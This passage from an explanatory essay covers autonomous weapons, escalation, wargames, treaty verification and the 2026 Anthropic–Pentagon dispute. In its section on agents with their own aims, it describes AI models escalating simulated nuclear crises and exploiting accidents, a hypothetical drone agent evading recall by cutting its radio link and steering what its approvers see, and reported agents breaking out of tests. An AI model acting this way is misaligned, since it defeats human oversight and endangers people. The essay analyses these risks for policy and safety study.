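The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had an automatic safeguard of a kind that two hostile armies lack. It paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but deaths in a military clash can't be undone. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps to end a crash, but a border clash has no equally reliable mechanism for restoring calm.

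In other ways the comparison makes war look too fast. Programs can trade in thousandths of a second, while a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to cover 20 kilometres. Nearly all the time before the second deadly attack in the timetable was flying time. A commander who understood what was happening could have used that time to recall the drones, if their radio link still worked. Weapons also run out, because an attack drone is destroyed when it dives onto its target, whereas a program can buy and sell the same shares all day.

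Faster weapons would be less reassuring. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second would cover the same 20 kilometres in 20 seconds. CNAS (2021), the think tank where Scharre works, describes Chinese scholars who expect a battlefield "singularity" and Americans who expect "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. If combat became that fast, leaders might no longer be able to manage escalation, and wars could become much harder to end.

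The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence about how quickly or how far a military clash would escalate.

### The fear of being hit first

A weapon can make war more likely even if it is never fired, by making a government afraid to wait. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government loses nothing if peace holds, 4 if it starts a war and 10 if its rival does. Its expected loss from waiting is 10 multiplied by the probability that the rival is about to attack, so striking first looks better once that probability exceeds 40%.

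If autonomous weapons made a surprise attack twice as damaging, so that being hit first meant a loss of 20, a 20% chance of attack would be enough reason to attack first. The rival can do the same calculation, and if it realises that its neighbour now needs less provocation to attack, it has more reason to attack first itself. Two governments that both want peace can frighten each other into war this way.

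Autonomous weapons may make waiting more dangerous. Sauer points out that swarms, and small weapons that are stealthy or fly very low, are hard to detect and defend against. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by Burgess Laird of RAND, an American research institute, adds that moving such weapons into position during a crisis could be enough to create fear of a decisive strike. Once fighting had begun, a government might also escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons, for fear of losing at machine speed.

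But autonomous weapons could also make waiting safer. Thousands of small drones scattered among barns and trucks are harder to destroy in one attack than a few dozen aircraft at a known airfield. A state that expected most of its drones to survive would have less reason to use them first. The danger therefore seems greatest where autonomous weapons threaten valuable targets that an army can't hide or replace.

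Leaders also need time to send and interpret signals. Laird describes a conflict in which one side reduces its attacks to make room for negotiations. Weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might classify the lull as weakness and attack harder. They might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. Programmers could tell a weapon to stop when the enemy stops, but they would have to guess in advance how the enemy would show restraint. The enemy could also exploit this rule by pretending to pull back.

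Laird accepts that people misread such signals too, but thinks machines would make the problem worse. He also sees a conflict between officers, who want to act before the enemy can respond, and political leaders, who may want to give a nuclear-armed enemy time to think.

### When the targets matter to nuclear forces

The same radar or command post may serve both a country's ordinary forces and its nuclear forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a Washington think tank, calls such targets "entangled" and says that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on them in a conventional war. The attacker might want only to weaken the enemy's ordinary defences, but the defender might fear for its nuclear weapons.

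Laird gives the example of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, separated from the rest of the country. In his hypothetical war, set around 2030, NATO is trying to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic region and sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO sees this as an ordinary part of the campaign, but Moscow might think NATO was starting to dismantle the network that Russia's nuclear arsenal relies on, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still could.

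This danger doesn't depend on autonomy, because cruise missiles or piloted aircraft could attack the same radars. The Carnegie Endowment's argument is not about autonomous weapons. Laird claims only that autonomous weapons could increase Russia's existing fear of American precision weapons. He also expected Russia to give autonomous weapons a much lower priority than nuclear and hypersonic missiles. Since Russia now appears to field autonomous weapons, NATO, too, may have to worry about surprise attacks.

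A government that fears for its nuclear forces may automate them. Most accounts describe Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, as a way to retaliate even if an attack had cut off the leadership. If the system detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

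Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that much depends on a state's confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of its second strike can wait and keep people in charge, while one that doubts it has more reason to take risks with automation. If he is right, making nuclear forces less vulnerable could reduce the danger from AI without restricting AI.

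The best-known false alarm illustrates the case for keeping people in charge. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Oko didn't use machine learning, and newer software might have avoided its error. But developers would have to train that software on simulated attacks, because there has never been a large nuclear attack. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted such software too much would not question it as Petrov questioned Oko.

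Horowitz thinks it is too early for evidence to show whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Armies are often slow to adopt unproven technology, and the dangers of AI could make governments more cautious. He expects the risk to change over time, because people may trust a technology too much when it is new and too little once it has improved.

### What happened in the wargames

No two countries have faced each other in a crisis with large autonomous forces, so researchers have tried to simulate one. In a RAND wargame, China was the leading power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

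In this game, the machines escalated in ways that the players didn't expect and couldn't manage, according to Wong. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the report she and her colleagues wrote on the game for RAND, likewise found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

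The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. This resembles the game of chicken, in which a driver might throw away the steering wheel to prove that he can't swerve. An army that puts its weapons on automatic makes its threat to respond more believable because it gives up some of its power to hold back. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for the same reason. So governments may have an incentive to give up control of their weapons when they most need it.

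The RAND game shows that people can imagine a plausible route to accidental escalation and then follow it, but not how likely that route is. It was a single exploratory game, and its designers had to decide in advance how weapons that didn't yet exist would behave. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns more generally against using games about combat to study deterrence and escalation. The two subjects require different information, and designing one game that handles both rigorously is extremely difficult.

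A later set of games was better suited to measuring cause and effect because it was run as a randomised trial. In these crisis simulations, held in early 2023, CSIS varied how much players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. Players generally tried to combine several kinds of pressure, including diplomacy and economic coercion.

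The CSIS result gives some reason to doubt that AI alone will make leaders reckless. But it doesn't contradict the RAND result, because CSIS tested how people plan when they are unsure about a rival's technology. The danger in the RAND game came from weapons acting faster than people could plan. A government might choose the same cautious strategy whether or not its rival had autonomous weapons, and still find that the weapons had started fighting.

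### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have put AI in charge of both sides of a simulated crisis. They use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, because these can read a description of a crisis and choose a response. The experiments are relevant mainly to a risk other than autonomous weapons, which is that commanders or officials will ask such models what to do. Unlike a language model that advises or leads a country in a game, the software that picks out a truck for a drone doesn't weigh threats or a country's reputation.

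According to Payne, an early study by Rivera and colleagues in 2024 found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Another early study compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

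Payne, of King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on Cold War rivals. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither could see the other's choice until it had made its own.

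At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Opponents reduced their own aggression after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all of them against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of the time. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how far it would escalate under one.

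Payne also included accidents, which bring the experiment closer to the border case. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. It disclosed the accident only to that model, so the action looked deliberate to its opponent. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains.

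Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. One of these actions was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a large nuclear campaign that GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited" to military targets. GPT-5.2's choices also contributed to the outcome, because a random escalation leads to all-out war much more easily from a nuclear campaign than from a border patrol.

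These rates shouldn't be read as forecasts. The tournament was small and had no human players for comparison. Its games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as just another move. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

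*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on much simpler problems. The researchers gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on six standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. In each scenario, a model chose once between two actions. In the main results, each model in effect played against itself, and the researchers counted how often the outcome was best for the two players combined.

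The models missed that outcome 39% of the time. They reached the best joint outcome in 47% of prisoner's dilemma cases and 77% of chicken cases. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, the overall scores barely changed, so the results aren't just random variation.

In one scenario, which closely resembles the choice in the border case, a defence minister must decide whether to accept a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them, without knowing what a rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. This fits their overall records in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. But the 39% figure combines failures to coordinate, as in the stag hunt, with refusals to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where a model may have fully understood the game.

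In six models tested with extra instructions, a trusted mediator who recommended actions to both sides raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. But reassurance sometimes backfired. In the game of chicken, exchanging messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and agreeing on binding contracts raised it to 38%. When models learned that the other side would swerve, they often drove straight on. A government relying on advice from such models might respond to a rival's offer of restraint by pressing its advantage.

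The two studies are hard to reconcile if each model behaves consistently across settings. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons the most persistently in Payne's tournament, while two newer Claude models were among the most cooperative in the shorter tests. The newer versions and the different task may each explain some of this. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to their scenarios, several models became noticeably more selfish. A model's good record in one test is therefore weak evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis, where both the problem and its wording would be different.

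### When nobody is on board

There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons could make crises easier to control. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, losing a drone provoked less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The RAND game is consistent with this. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. The losses in their game didn't stay limited to robots, and she recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

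Both results suggest that governments respond more strongly to lost lives than to lost equipment. In the timetable above, the ministers might have ignored the loss of a patrol drone. The crisis became serious because the drones then attacked a gun with a crew. An army could therefore avoid much of the danger by allowing its autonomous weapons to attack only uncrewed targets, but it would give up many of the targets that matter most in a war.

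Because a drone has no crew to protect, its owners can also program it to hold fire until someone has investigated, whereas a pilot under fire may shoot back to save his life. Sauer reports this argument, although he favours a ban. Such restraint can end the chain of replies even if only one army shows it. If each northern attack triggers an average of two southern ones, but each southern attack triggers only 0.4 northern ones, a full round multiplies the number of attacks by 0.8, so the clash tends to die out.

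That army would have to accept losses while it waited, and waiting would become harder the more it feared a disarming first strike. It would also give up some of the weapons' speed, and a gun that protects a ship's crew can't wait for an investigation. But an army could let defensive guns shoot down incoming weapons automatically and require a person to approve any attack on the place they came from. In the timetable, this rule would have prevented all 15 deaths if the officers had refused to approve the attacks.

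Governments may also be more willing to risk a clash when they have no crew to lose. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes starting a fight politically easier. They expect this to make small conflicts between rivals of similar strength more likely, and any of these could grow into a larger war. The RAND game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An enemy that expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason to hold its fire.

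The two effects could easily offset each other. Suppose two rivals would have five clashes in a decade with crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is then about 10%. If drones halved the risk from each clash but led to 15 clashes, the chance would rise to about 14%. With only eight clashes, it would fall to about 8%. Wargames about a single lost drone can help estimate how a government would respond, but they can't show how many more drones it would send.

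## Could a weapon run by advanced AI pursue aims of its own?

None of the weapons accidents described so far required a machine with a plan. The software in an attack drone turns camera images into labels with confidence scores, such as a 92% chance that an object is a truck, and a simple program steers the drone towards any object that scores highly enough. This software fits what Rendall and colleagues call narrow AI, whose functions stay within specific domains. It can direct the drone at the wrong object, but it can't work out that an officer who can recall the drone is keeping it from its target.

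A general AI agent in control of a weapon might pursue aims of its own. Such an agent is typically a large language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code or, in principle, a radio link to a fleet of drones. People give it a task, and it breaks the task into steps, tries them, checks the results and revises its plan, sometimes for hours with nobody directing it. An agent in charge of weapons might read intelligence reports, rank targets, assign drones and send more where the first ones missed. An agent has an aim, in the sense used here, if it keeps working towards a certain result and looks for another route when someone blocks the first, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

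| Danger | Drone that recognises targets | Agent that directs many drones |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier | Yes | Yes, especially if it relies on the drones' labels |
| Replying to enemy weapons faster than officers can follow | Yes | Yes |
| Learning a substitute for the intended goal | In a simple form, such as recognising tyre tracks instead of trucks | Yes, and it can make long plans to reach it |
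| Working around an order to stop | No | Possibly |
| Misleading the person who approves attacks | Only by mislabelling an object | Possibly, by choosing what that person sees |

### How an agent can learn the wrong aim

Developers can't write an aim directly into a large AI model. They train it by scoring its behaviour over many attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may then pursue what the score measured instead of what the developers intended.

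In a hypothetical example, an army trains an agent to direct drones against enemy radars. The army wants its own aircraft to fly past safely, but the agent's designers find it easier to score how long the radars are off. They award one point for each minute that each of ten radars stays off, or up to 600 points for a one-hour mission. The agent might discover that destroying one power station shuts down all ten radars at once. If the simulation leaves out the hospital that depends on the same power station, the agent gets the full score, and its designers may not notice the problem until a real war.

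An order to stop can become an obstacle in much the same way. Suppose officers recall the drones halfway through one simulated mission in 50. An agent that obeys gets only 300 of the mission's 600 points. If the designers subtract 200 points for ignoring a recall, an agent that ignores it still gets 400, so training makes disobedience more likely. Raising the penalty to 500 points would make obeying the better choice. But an agent that had already moved its radio relay behind a hill would get all 600 points, because the recall would never reach it and the penalty would not apply.

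Testers could easily miss an agent that cut its own link. It would average 600 points per mission, against 594 for an agent that always obeyed, so it would just look 1% better. An AI can also behave differently under pressure than it did in testing, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's simulated crises.

The designers could instead give a recalled agent the 300 points it would otherwise have earned. It would then gain nothing by dodging a recall. But it would have no reason to protect the radio link either, so unless the designers foresaw this and fixed it too, the agent might move the relay behind the hill for a trivial benefit, such as saving a little fuel.

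Requiring a person to approve each attack would help. But if the agent is rewarded when officers approve, and it chooses which pictures they see, training may favour pictures that win approval over pictures that show the target accurately. The crew of the Vincennes had the correct altitude on a screen and misread it, but an officer who depended on such an agent might never see the correct information.

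A widely repeated story from 2023 illustrates the same logic, but it never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator told it to spare a site, it killed the operator. When it lost points for that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force denied running any such simulation.

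### What AI agents did in 2026

The best evidence comes from general agents working on computers, with no weapons involved. According to an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, and METR judged that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

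The Hugging Face break-in resembles the radar example in that the agents pursued a high score on the test and went well beyond what anyone had authorised. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence of wrong aims, because people had set up the tests incorrectly and a model may not have been able to tell that it was attacking a real organisation.

*Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that three other developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have all said since July that models under test did things they had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some models got onto the internet and into various websites, though without major consequences so far. Dima also reports that Anthropic is adding six weeks of work to each new model, before large-scale training, to anchor it in human values. The company presumably wouldn't add this much work if it thought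 it had solved the problem. It will review the delay in January and may extend it.

Much of this doesn't carry over to weapons. The agents had the tools and skills to get past digital barriers because their task was to attack computers. They could also try again easily, while an attack drone usually gets one attempt. And these agents were exchanging messages during a single incident, so 700 out of 1,200 isn't the rate at which agents in general exceed their orders. But the incidents show that general agents can break limits that their developers thought were secure, and that many agents can do it together. An army that used hundreds of copies of one agent would have to take both possibilities seriously.

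### How close are such agents to weapons?

A sceptic could reply that today's weapons are too simple and limited for any of this. A small attack drone can't recharge itself, load another warhead or copy itself onto a second drone. An agent controlling 50 drones with 40 minutes of battery life each could carry out at most 50 attacks, all within 40 minutes, unless soldiers launched more. These limits come from batteries and people, so they hold even if the agent disobeys every order.

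This is a good answer to fears about a single drone, but a weaker one when an agent directs many. Fifty attacks in 40 minutes on a tense border could start a war. The agent may not need direct control of the weapons, because if officers trust its list of targets, they will launch the next 50 drones themselves.

Armed forces are starting to connect general AI to targeting, though less is publicly documented than headlines suggest. The day Bloomberg News reported the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, the department announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to get better information to commanders faster. Bloomberg also reported that the military had used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from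 Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, had already listed operational planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

Stanley also said that human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision, and the Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets autonomously. No public evidence contradicts that denial. Officials have acknowledged that general AI helps people gather information and plan operations, and that they want agents to do more of this for targeting. They haven't published how often commanders reject an agent's output, or how often that output is wrong. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether people are making the decisions themselves or mostly approving what the agents produce.

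Rendall and colleagues worry about a much larger danger, that a race between the United States and China could produce AI far more intelligent than people and beyond anyone's control. If they are right, giving up autonomous weapons would remove one way such a system could do harm but not the danger itself, because an agent that can break into companies' computers doesn't need an army's drones to do harm.

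### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A bitter public dispute broke out in 2026 over whether general AI is ready to run weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two, according to Judge Rita Lin's account of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

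In his statement of 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. But he argued that today's most advanced general models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

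He was worried mainly about mistakes, and he did not accuse Claude in his statement of having aims of its own. The statement also included no test results or error rate, so outsiders had to take much of the company's judgment on trust. But neither side in the lawsuit disputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, or that the risk grows when they act as agents with little supervision. Anthropic supplied the evidence for this, and the government could have contested it.

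Pentagon officials argued mostly about who should decide how the military could use Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk to the military, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

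On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within days.

The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later backed away from the claim about Anthropic's access to the model. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. This helped Anthropic in court, but it also means the company couldn't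 intervene if a deployed model started to pursue the wrong aim.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a November television interview in which Michael made a simpler argument. He said that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a supplier that forbids using its software for weapons development or battlefield management is a supply chain risk. His description of the restrictions is hard to reconcile with Lin's account, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute and neither covered weapons development in general.

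The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government, made the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The argument has some merit, because a commander whose planning software refused a lawful request during a battle would also have lost some control over it. Developers use the same kind of training to keep a model to its intended aims and to make it refuse certain tasks, and an army can't fully predict which requests the model will refuse. That is a reason to test the model thoroughly or buy another one, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

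### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had based its designation on two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the difference between the laws allowed the courts to reach opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
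| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation in April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She didn't believe officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier,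 but found that the wider penalties had no legal basis.

The majority in Washington found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, and held that the cause was the company's refusal to accept a contract term, Mondaq reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited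 past refusals by Claude, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage, while the majority's better accounts for the words "any person". Neither ruling settled whether Claude, or any other general model, is reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

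The Pentagon began replacing Claude before the second ruling. Two weeks earlier, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was also starting to deploy other advanced models tuned for military use. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged them on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the judges had announced no decision by late November.

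OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon evidently accepts written limits of this kind, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been more about the wording, or about who would interpret it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

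A written limit also depends on someone being able to check that it is followed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic could not technically enforce its ban on lethal autonomous warfare or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had used the model to run an autonomous weapon, the company might never have found out.

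## Can a limit be verified?

Suppose the two governments in the border case agree not to install the update that lets their drones attack after losing contact with their pilots. Each then needs a way to check that the other hasn't installed it. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden software inside drones that the agreement allows, whereas inspectors enforcing a treaty on warships look for the ships themselves.

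### What an inspector would find

An inspector would see the same motors, cameras, radios and explosives before and after a software update that made a weapon fully autonomous. Gubrud and Altmann recognised this problem early, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts who want a ban. They noted that some weapons already find, track and rank targets for an operator, and that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

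Terminal guidance makes the inspector's job harder. The agreement would probably allow it, because a person picks the target. But a drone with terminal guidance needs a camera, a processor and software that can follow a tank, and once it has these, it may need no new hardware to start looking for tanks by itself.

A weapon's hardware sometimes indicates that it is autonomous. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reasoned that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to an operator is probably meant to be autonomous. The Russian drones that flew at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas to link them to an operator, so they would have looked suspicious. But a cheat could add a cheap radio, and Gubrud acknowledged that having a radio link doesn't prove a weapon needs it.

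Inspecting the software is not much more promising. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) explains that machine learning produces code that even talented engineers can't decipher, and that armies guard their code closely. An army could change the code as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann thought it nearly impossible to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option.

The number of drones is a smaller problem than it seems. Suppose a state has secretly updated 5% of its fleet. If inspectors could always recognise the update, checking 60 drones at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one updated drone, whether the fleet had 5,000 drones or two million. If they recognised it only one time in ten, their chance would fall to about 26%. The state could also keep the updated drones out of the sample by storing them somewhere the inspectors didn't know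 about.

### How fast could a state break out?

A sudden breakout from a limit succeeds if the cheat can gain a usable advantage before others detect the violation and respond. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Mittelsteadt quotes, held that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheat its benefit.

The table compares two kinds of breakout, using invented times.

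| | Switching on hidden software | Building a fleet of large drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time the cheat needs | 12 hours | 12 months |
| Time the rival needs to detect it | 3 days | 3 months |
| Time the rival needs to respond | 12 hours with its own update ready, 3 months without | 6 months |
| Cheat's head start | 3 days or about 3 months | None |

A rival with its own update ready can shorten the head start from months to days. But being ready also puts the rival within 12 hours of its own breakout, so each side's precaution increases the risk to the other. Even a three-day head start might be long enough for a surprise attack on airfields and depots.

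Gubrud and Altmann argued that testing could give a cheating state away, because an army can't rely on weapons it has never tried, and powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing that a state would struggle to hide. If so, the state would have to start preparing long before it switched its weapons to autonomous operation, and its rivals would have more time to notice. This argument is persuasive for swarms designed to attack warships, but less so for small drones. In the Ukrainian trial of terminal guidance, each drone flew two kilometres and attacked one vehicle. A secret test of autonomous targeting could look much the same, and a state could pass it off as a test of permitted guidance.

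### Proof that a person gave the order

Since nobody can easily prove that a weapon lacks autonomy, Gubrud suggested verifying that a person made each decision to attack. The scheme he and Altmann had sketched would work roughly as follows:

1. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
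2. A tamper-proof recorder on the console computes a "hash" of this file, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and notes the time. The army keeps the file itself.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second recorder on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the recorders and copy the hashes.
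5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the army for the file, computes its hash again and compares the two.

Gubrud and Altmann call the recorders "glass boxes" because everyone would know how their hardware and software worked. The hash makes later tampering easy to detect. Mittelsteadt illustrates this with the Book of Genesis, whose nearly 40,000 words become a string of 64 characters. Changing even one letter would produce a very different string, and it is practically impossible to recover the text from the string.

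The inspectors would learn very little about the army's methods. Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who stole the organisation's database would get only gibberish. That's slightly too optimistic, because the recorded times would show when and how often the army attacked unless the organisation encrypted those times too.

An army could cheat the scheme in several ways. The hash can confirm that nobody has altered the file, but not that the operator thought about the decision. An officer could press the button for every target the software proposed, and the recording would look fine. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't establish that they had it. An army could also launch unregistered drones without recorders and deny owning them.

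The scheme seems designed mainly for weapons that fire a gun or missile and return, but a small attack drone that dives onto its target will probably destroy its recorder. The console's record would survive, but it might be misleading. If a pilot locks onto a tank, jamming cuts the link, and the drone's software then switches the target to a bus, the army would have a genuine record of a human order to attack a tank. Investigators would need evidence from the scene to discover the switch.

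Even so, the records could have helped in a case like the one in Libya, where outside experts couldn't tell whether a person or a program had chosen the targets. Under this scheme, a government accused of an autonomous attack could produce evidence that it was innocent, and failing to do so would count against it. Gubrud thought this prospect should be enough to deter cheating, backed up by some random checks and ordinary intelligence work. It might deter a state that cared about its reputation, but it would do little to stop one planning a surprise attack, because the records matter only after the attack.

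### Looking inside the weapon

The checks Mittelsteadt proposes could reveal a violation before an attack. Outside inspectors would examine the weapon and, in some versions, leave a monitoring device on it.

| Method | What it checks | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
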